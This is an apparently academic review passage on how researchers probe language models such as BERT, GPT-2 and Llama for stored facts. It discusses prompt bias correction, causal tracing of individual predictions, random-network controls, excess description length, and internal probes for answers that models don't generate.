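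A later causal analysis, *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2022), traced misleading scores to three sources: the wording of the prompt, the name used for the subject, and the overlap between the test facts and a model's training text. BERT-large's accuracy at identifying the languages people speak ranged from 3.90% to 65.44% across prompts with the same meaning.

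### Subtracting the prompt's preferences

In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) retrained and tested OptiPrompt, using five random vectors per relation and allowing only answers of the right type, such as cities for a birthplace. Their scores are therefore not comparable with the original ones. With BERT-base, for example, the restriction on answers raises the manual prompts' score on LAMA from 31.1% to 37.1%.

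They first tested prompt bias alone by always giving, for each relation, the answer that the prompt favours without a subject. On LAMA, this scored 5.23% with the manual prompts, 6.36% with LPAQA, 13.52% with AutoPrompt and 16.47% with OptiPrompt. (The last figure matches the WIKI-UNI score above only by coincidence.) OptiPrompt's score is close to the 17.3% for always giving the majority label and the 16.6% it scored on a random network, so it seems to have learned the majority label for most relations. On WIKI-UNI, prompt bias alone scored less than 2% with every kind of prompt.

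Xu and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. They ran each query twice, once with the subject s and once with [MASK] in its place, and took BERT's final vector at the blank each time. They then subtracted the second vector from the first:

V_corrected = V(s) − V([MASK])

BERT's output stage then scores the possible answers from the corrected vector. These scores are linear in the vector, so the subtraction amounts to ranking each answer y by the ratio

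P(y | s) / P(y | [MASK])

if one ignores a fixed term that the output stage may add for each token. The corrected prediction is the answer whose probability the subject raises by the largest factor. For the manual prompt about religion, BERT-base gives "Christian" a probability of about 90% without any subject. It also answers "Christian" for Albanians, but the correction changes this to "Muslim", the answer in LAMA.

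The table shows by how many percentage points OptiPrompt beats the manual prompts.

| Model | LAMA, before | LAMA, after | WIKI-UNI, before | WIKI-UNI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.6 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| BERT-large | 13.7 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 12.1 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

On BERT-base, the correction lowers OptiPrompt from 49.7% to 34.1% on LAMA and the manual prompts from 37.1% to 32.4%, which removes almost all of OptiPrompt's lead. Xu and colleagues conclude that elaborate prompts owe their scores mainly to bias that fits the test set, although they treat OptiPrompt as a partial exception. Results on the larger models support this exception. On BERT-large, nearly half of OptiPrompt's lead on LAMA remains, and its small lead on WIKI-UNI doesn't change.

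Two choices in the experiment may make OptiPrompt look worse. Restricting the answers to the right type removes the advantage OptiPrompt gained over the manual prompts by learning that type. This may be one reason why its corrected lead on BERT-base is much smaller than its 8.7-point lead over them on LAMA-hard. Xu and colleagues also made 50 passes through the training facts instead of ten, with a learning rate ten times as high, which may have strengthened the preference for common answers.

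### What else the subtraction removes

The correction can also turn a well-founded answer into a wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt without a subject gives jazz a probability of 60% and blues 1%. For a jazz musician whose genre the model has stored, the probabilities rise to 90% and 5%. Adding the subject has multiplied the probability of jazz by 1.5 and that of blues by 5, so the corrected answer is blues.

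This is a practical concern, because the manual prompts lost 4.7 points on LAMA with BERT-base even though nobody had tuned them on any facts. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses and others may have been stored facts, but the scores don't show how many were of each kind.

Xu and colleagues ran two checks, but neither shows whether the correction spares stored facts. In the first, they found that for AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, up to about 90% of the facts BERT got wrong only after the correction had true answers that the prompt favours. But the correction works against favoured answers by design, so the losses would be concentrated among them even if BERT had stored every one of these facts. In the second, they deleted all facts whose answers were among a prompt's 32 most favoured. The correction raised accuracy on the rest of LAMA, by as much as 10.8 points for LPAQA, which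 shows that bias can hide other answers. But the deleted facts, about two thirds of LAMA for OptiPrompt, are the ones the correction is most likely to harm.

The results on WIKI-UNI are better evidence for the correction, which raised accuracy there by 2.6 to 4.6 points for all four kinds of prompts on all three models. Guessing common answers barely raises accuracy on this test, so the bias must have been keeping the models from giving some correct answers. With manual prompts, the accuracy of Llama 2 7B, a larger model from 2023, also rose from 27.5% to 31.9%.

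However, WIKI-UNI has its own bias, and BERT may score lower on it partly because BERT has stored fewer of its facts. WIKI-UNI gives a little-known town the same weight as London, and BERT's training text probably contains less about people born in the town. Its facts are also drawn at random from Wikidata, whereas LAMA's facts come with passages in Wikipedia, on which BERT trained.

The figures from Xu and colleagues suggest that this effect is large. With manual prompts, BERT-base scored 17.1 points lower on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA, while always giving the prompt's favourite answer scored only 4.2 points lower. Losing the correct guesses from a single favourite answer therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the drop, though this comparison is crude because a prompt can favour several answers at once. Deleting the answers below the median limits the slant towards rare ones. The comparison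 between prompts is also safer than the absolute scores, because both prompts are tested on the same facts. OptiPrompt's lead of two or three points on WIKI-UNI is thus decent evidence of better retrieval, but the lead could be larger or smaller for common answers.

Prompt designers can also counter the bias during tuning. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this. According to Youssef and colleagues, it makes all possible answers equally probable when there is no subject. The method reduced the bias and raised accuracy, so better scores do not have to come from stronger preferences for particular answers.

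### Sorting single predictions

The tests so far compare averages over many facts. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, instead tried to find out how a model arrives at individual predictions. Their method, PrISM, collects clear examples of four cases for a given model:

- **Generic language modelling.** The model continues an ordinary sentence from Wikipedia, and the next word is not the answer to a factual question.
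- **Guesswork.** The model gives an answer of the right type about an obscure subject, but the answer is among its top three for only one wording of the question.
- **Heuristics.** The subject is an invented name, so the model can't have stored anything about it. The same answer still appears in the top three for at least five wordings, and one known shortcut can explain it.
- **Exact recall.** The answer is correct and appears in the top three for at least five wordings. The subject's Wikipedia page has more than 1,000 views by their measure, and no known shortcut explains the answer.

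They check for three shortcuts. Two are the kinds of clues in names that Poerner and colleagues had filtered out of LAMA, and the third is a prompt that makes the answer likely even when the subject is only "he", "she" or "it". GPT-2 XL correctly answered that Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore, which counts as exact recall. It answered Japan for the invented Hirashima Hideyoshi because of the name, and Canada for the invented Balo Windhair because of the prompt.

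Saynova and colleagues then applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They disturbed the subject's vectors so that the prediction became less probable, then restored one internal state at a time to see how much of the probability came back. For exact recall, the middle-layer states at the subject's last token mattered most, which is where earlier research had found that such models retrieve facts. For guesswork and generic text, late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most, and for heuristics no single position stood out.

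They also blocked the flow of information from the subject to the end of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, this cut the probability of the prediction by up to 80% for exact recall, about 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. It made almost no difference for heuristics. A small classifier given the results of causal tracing identified the correct case out of the four 72 to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

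These differences can disappear when results are averaged. When Saynova and colleagues mixed predictions from exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in equal parts, causal tracing again showed the pattern of exact recall. They also found that a shortcut could explain 510 of the 1,209 correct GPT-2 XL predictions they examined from CounterFact, a dataset researchers often use to study how models recall facts.

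PrISM's labels are also uncertain. Its filters show only that a model could have used a shortcut, and they miss some shortcuts. They could not account for 1,771 consistent answers that GPT-2 XL gave about invented subjects, such as that "Nina Schopenhauer" worked in philosophy.

Saynova and colleagues did not test tuned prompts. Their method would need changes to work with OptiPrompt, because tuned vectors have no paraphrases. Invented subjects would still be useful, since any answer OptiPrompt gives about a person who doesn't exist must come from the prompt or the name.

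## Whether tuning elicits or teaches: work from 2022 to 2026

The tests on BERT did not settle how much of OptiPrompt's score comes from stored facts and how much from the training facts. From 2022 on, researchers asked more generally whether tuning elicits what a model already stores or teaches it something new. Some of their results change how much we can conclude from the 2021 random-model control.

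### What a prompt can learn on a random network

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan tuned a prefix of 200 vectors so that GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, would identify a word's part of speech. The model receives the prefix, a sentence and one word from that sentence, and picks one of 48 tags. For comparison, they trained two ordinary probes on GPT-2's internal vectors. They also ran all three methods on a GPT-2 with random weights, and repeated all the experiments with random tags, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

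| Method | Real tags, GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned prefix | 94.28 | 13.14 | 74.48 | 7.66 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.01 | 47.89 | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 38.84 | 48.75 | 35.76 |
| Always the most common tag | 12.58 | 12.58 | 6.58 | 6.58 |

On the real tags, the prefix did best on GPT-2 and barely beat always guessing the most common tag on the random network. The results were similar on four other tasks, including recognising names. Li and colleagues concluded that a prefix learns little on its own, so its high score must reflect what GPT-2 has learned about grammar.

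The random tags make this conclusion doubtful. They can't have been in GPT-2's pretraining data, so the prefix must have learned them from the training examples. It scored 68 points higher than always predicting the most common tag when used with the pretrained network, but only one point higher with the random network.

The likely reason is that a prefix does no computing of its own. It can learn that "cat" has the tag for verbs only if the network recognises the word and carries this information to the position where the answer appears. GPT-2 learned to do this in pretraining, while a random network mostly scrambles its input. A probe has its own layers, so it depends less on the network. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that noise in the random network makes it harder for the prefix to learn, but they consider the question open.

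The random-model control therefore understates how much a prompt can learn from the training facts, as Zhong and colleagues had suspected. OptiPrompt's 16.6% on a random BERT is only a lower bound on that amount.

The 74.48% doesn't apply to OptiPrompt, though. The prefix has 200 vectors and about 116,000 training examples, while OptiPrompt has five vectors and at most 800 examples. Most words in the test sentences presumably also occur in the training sentences, so memorising their tags helps. OptiPrompt can't benefit in this way because none of its test facts occur in training.

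How much a prompt can learn also depends on the type of random network. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, tuned prefixes of six vectors for small networks that predict coin flips. With such a prefix, an untrained Transformer (the type of network used in BERT and GPT-2) predicted almost as well as possible, although its predictions quickly got worse on sequences longer than those in the tuning data. An untrained LSTM, an older type of network, hardly improved. Predicting coin flips is far simpler than tagging words, which may be why the Transformer needed no training for it.

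The same experiments support OptiPrompt's use of free vectors. On pretrained networks, the tuned vectors worked better than every possible sequence of six real tokens. But no prefix made these networks optimal at predicting a mixture of two particular coins, whereas tuning all the weights did. Prompts seem unable to teach some things, even with free vectors.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for random-network controls in general. Probes and many other methods of explaining networks also produce plausible findings on random networks, so the paper recommends testing each finding against a randomised version of the same network. It suggests using several randomised versions, such as one with only a single block of layers randomised, because each can rule out a different explanation.

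### Counting the bits

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much information a model takes from the training data during fine-tuning, which offers an alternative to randomising the network. A model that already has an ability should need only a little information to show it, while a model without the ability has to get it from the examples.

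Excess description length, or EDL, is

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

xᵢ is a training question, yᵢ is its correct answer, and θᵢ₋₁ is the model just before it trains on that example. The loss ℓ is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, which is the number of bits needed to send the answer to someone who has the same model. The sum runs over the first pass through all n examples. L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on new examples, so the second term is the number of bits that n new answers would take to send after training.

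In an example with invented numbers, a model is trained on four facts. Just before training on each fact, it gives the correct answer a probability of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, so its losses are 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits, or 7 in total. If the final model's average loss on a new fact is 1 bit, EDL is 7 − 4 × 1 = 3 bits. If the answers are instead random, with eight equally likely options, the loss is 3 bits per answer before training and still 3 bits on a new one afterwards, so EDL is 12 − 4 × 3 = 0.

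Donoway and colleagues describe three signs that distinguish elicitation from teaching:

- **EDL per example.** In elicitation it falls steadily as the training set grows. In teaching it may rise at first, because a model may have to see many parts of a skill before it can use any of them on new examples.
- **Total EDL.** It is small compared with the improvement in elicitation, and large in teaching.
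- **Bits per tuned parameter.** Methods that tune only a few parameters fall behind full fine-tuning once they have to absorb too much. This happens at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation and above about 1 bit in teaching.

They report that these signs held up in experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Teaching a model a related skill first could turn teaching into elicitation and cut the information thresholds by a factor of 10 to 100.

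Donoway and colleagues developed this measure for abilities such as arithmetic, so applying it to an OptiPrompt prompt that learns only the majority label requires inference. Suppose, for example, that there are 33 musical genres, half of all musicians play jazz, and the other 32 genres are equally common. A prompt that has learned nothing gives each genre a probability of 1/33, for a loss of about 5 bits per fact. A prompt that has learned only how common the genres are gives jazz a probability of 1/2 and every other genre 1/64. Its loss is 1 bit for a jazz musician and 6 bits for any other musician, an average of 3.5 bits.

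If the loss falls evenly from 5 to 3.5 bits over the first 20 facts and then stays there, EDL is about 16 bits. Accuracy rises from 3% to 50%, because the prompt now makes the model answer "jazz" every time. More training facts add nothing to the 16 bits, so EDL per fact falls from 0.16 bits with 100 facts to 0.02 with 800. EDL per fact rises within the first 20 facts, but a researcher who compared training sets of 100 to 800 facts would see only the fall. The third sign wouldn't help, because 16 bits spread over OptiPrompt's 3,840 parameters is 0.004 bits per parameter, which is below both thresholds.

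So learning the majority label would look like elicitation, even though the prompt has retrieved nothing about any particular musician. Donoway and colleagues recognise a similar problem with answer formats, which models also pick up from a few examples. They recommend scoring only the answer itself, but this wouldn't remove the majority-label problem, because the label is part of the answer. They also say that EDL doesn't show how a model improved, and that the cause may be a statistical regularity.

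Their sense of elicitation also differs from the one that matters for factual probing. A model may need very little information to improve on a benchmark even if it hasn't stored the benchmark's facts. The measure would be more useful if the training and test facts both had evenly spread answers, as in WIKI-UNI, because a prompt then couldn't save bits by learning which answers are common.

### Probing for answers that models don't give

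Researchers have also looked for stored facts by training a probe on a model's internal states. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They asked the models roughly 1,700 questions on four relations: who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, and which label represents a musician.

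For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. Another language model marked each answer as right or wrong. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer scores higher. Unlike LAMA, this measure doesn't depend on a single top answer.

The study compared four ways to score an answer. Three are external and use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. The fourth is internal. It uses a linear probe on the model's hidden state after the question and answer to estimate whether the answer is correct.

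One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The candidates included two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer ranked higher in three pairs when scored by the probability of generating it, in five when the model was asked whether each answer was correct, and in all eight when scored by the probe.

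The probe beat the best external score for every model and every relation, by a relative 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all wrong ones even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. But using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, partly because the correct answer was often missing from the sample. Adding it raised accuracy to 32.0%.

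Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions to keep the probe from learning facts from its training data. They trained it on 2,000 other questions and removed any that also appeared in the test. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that no one in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the other way round. They picked relations with many possible answers, so that guessing a common one would rarely work. They mostly used training questions that the model could already answer, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one from the same model, so that the probe would learn how the model represents a right answer rather than which questions are easy for the model.

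These precautions are stronger than keeping test facts out of the training set, but they don't work equally well for all four relations. Product names often contain the manufacturer's name, which is why Naive Bayes did so well on the manufacturer relation in LAMA. Gekhman and colleagues dropped questions that contain the full answer, but the Volvo question stayed in because the listed answer was "Volvo Buses". A probe could have learned that the right manufacturer often shares a word with the product. The marriage questions are better evidence because hardly any answer occurs twice, and the probe beat the external scores on those questions too.

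### Looking for stored facts without tuning

Two studies from 2026 avoid teaching the model facts by not tuning anything. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article up to the point where the answer appears, then either let it continue or asked it a question. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable responses were correct on either task. To count as known, a fact had to pass a harder test, in which the model answered four questions without the article. Two of these ran in the reverse direction, such as asking which band played its first gig at a certain club instead of where the band played it.

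By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, then among the strongest models, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. Without "thinking", which means writing out intermediate reasoning before answering, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts. Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that such models had stored but could not recall without it, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

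The 95 to 98% could include correct guesses, since an article gives many clues about what comes next. The researchers tried to exclude guessable facts, and the smallest model, with one billion parameters, failed on 85% of the facts despite having the same clues. That suggests the clues alone are rarely enough to guess the answer, although a stronger model can infer more from them. The definitions also widen the gap between stored and known facts, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four.

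Calderon and colleagues think that the hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out* may consist of facts that a model can recall in the right context. If so, a good prompt could elicit them without access to the model's internal states. Jiang and colleagues had made a similar argument about BERT, but they relied on better templates for the relation, while the context here is a passage from the article.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models an even smaller hint, the first token of the correct answer, and let them complete it. On English questions with answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token made the models less accurate.

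The first token also reveals part of the answer. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and gave each question both its own first token and its partner's. If the partner question were about the 1908 Olympics in London, for example, the model would have to continue both "P" and "L" for each year. Each token is right for one question and wrong for the other, so a token that is easy to continue in any context can't distort the comparison. They also matched the two tokens by the probability the model had assigned them, and used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's top predictions.

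They ran this crossed-cue control on four models. Right and wrong tokens changed the models' answers about equally often, so a changed answer is weak evidence of knowledge. But the models continued the right token with more confidence than the wrong one in 60 to 67% of the questions, compared with 50% by chance. If a model recognises the right start in some questions and is at chance in the rest, these figures correspond to recognition in about 20 to 33% of the questions. This estimate is crude, and some of the recognition could come from associations such as the nationality of a name. Still, the share is substantial for questions on which the model would have given the right start very little probability without the cue.

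The hint comes from the correct answer, so the method can only show which errors a model could recover from. LPAQA's count of facts that at least one prompt gets right has the same limit. When Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters without using the correct answer, it gained little, because it usually continued its own wrong start with more confidence.
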